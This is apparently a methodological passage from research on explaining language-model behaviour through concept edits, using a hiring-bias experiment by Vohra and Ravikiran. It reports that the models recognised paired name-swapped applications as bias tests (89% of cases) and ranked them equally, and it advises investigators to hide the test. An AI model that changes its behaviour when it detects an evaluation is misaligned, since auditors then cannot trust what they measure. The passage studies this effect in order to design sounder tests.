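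Using several versions of each concept value also helps guard against results that depend on a single version. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, and leaving out any one name changed no main contrast by more than 0.02, so one unusual name is unlikely to have produced the results. The results could still reflect associations that all the names in a group share, such as social class. The researchers also ran placebo comparisons between names from the same group to measure how large a difference the design produces when the concept doesn't change.

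Finally, the explained model may react to the experiment itself. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names of different races, and the models ranked them equally every time. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 0% for single applications and 2% for groups of applications that also differed in quality. An investigator who edits concepts should therefore show the model one version at a time or vary other things as well, and then use the regression to separate the effects.
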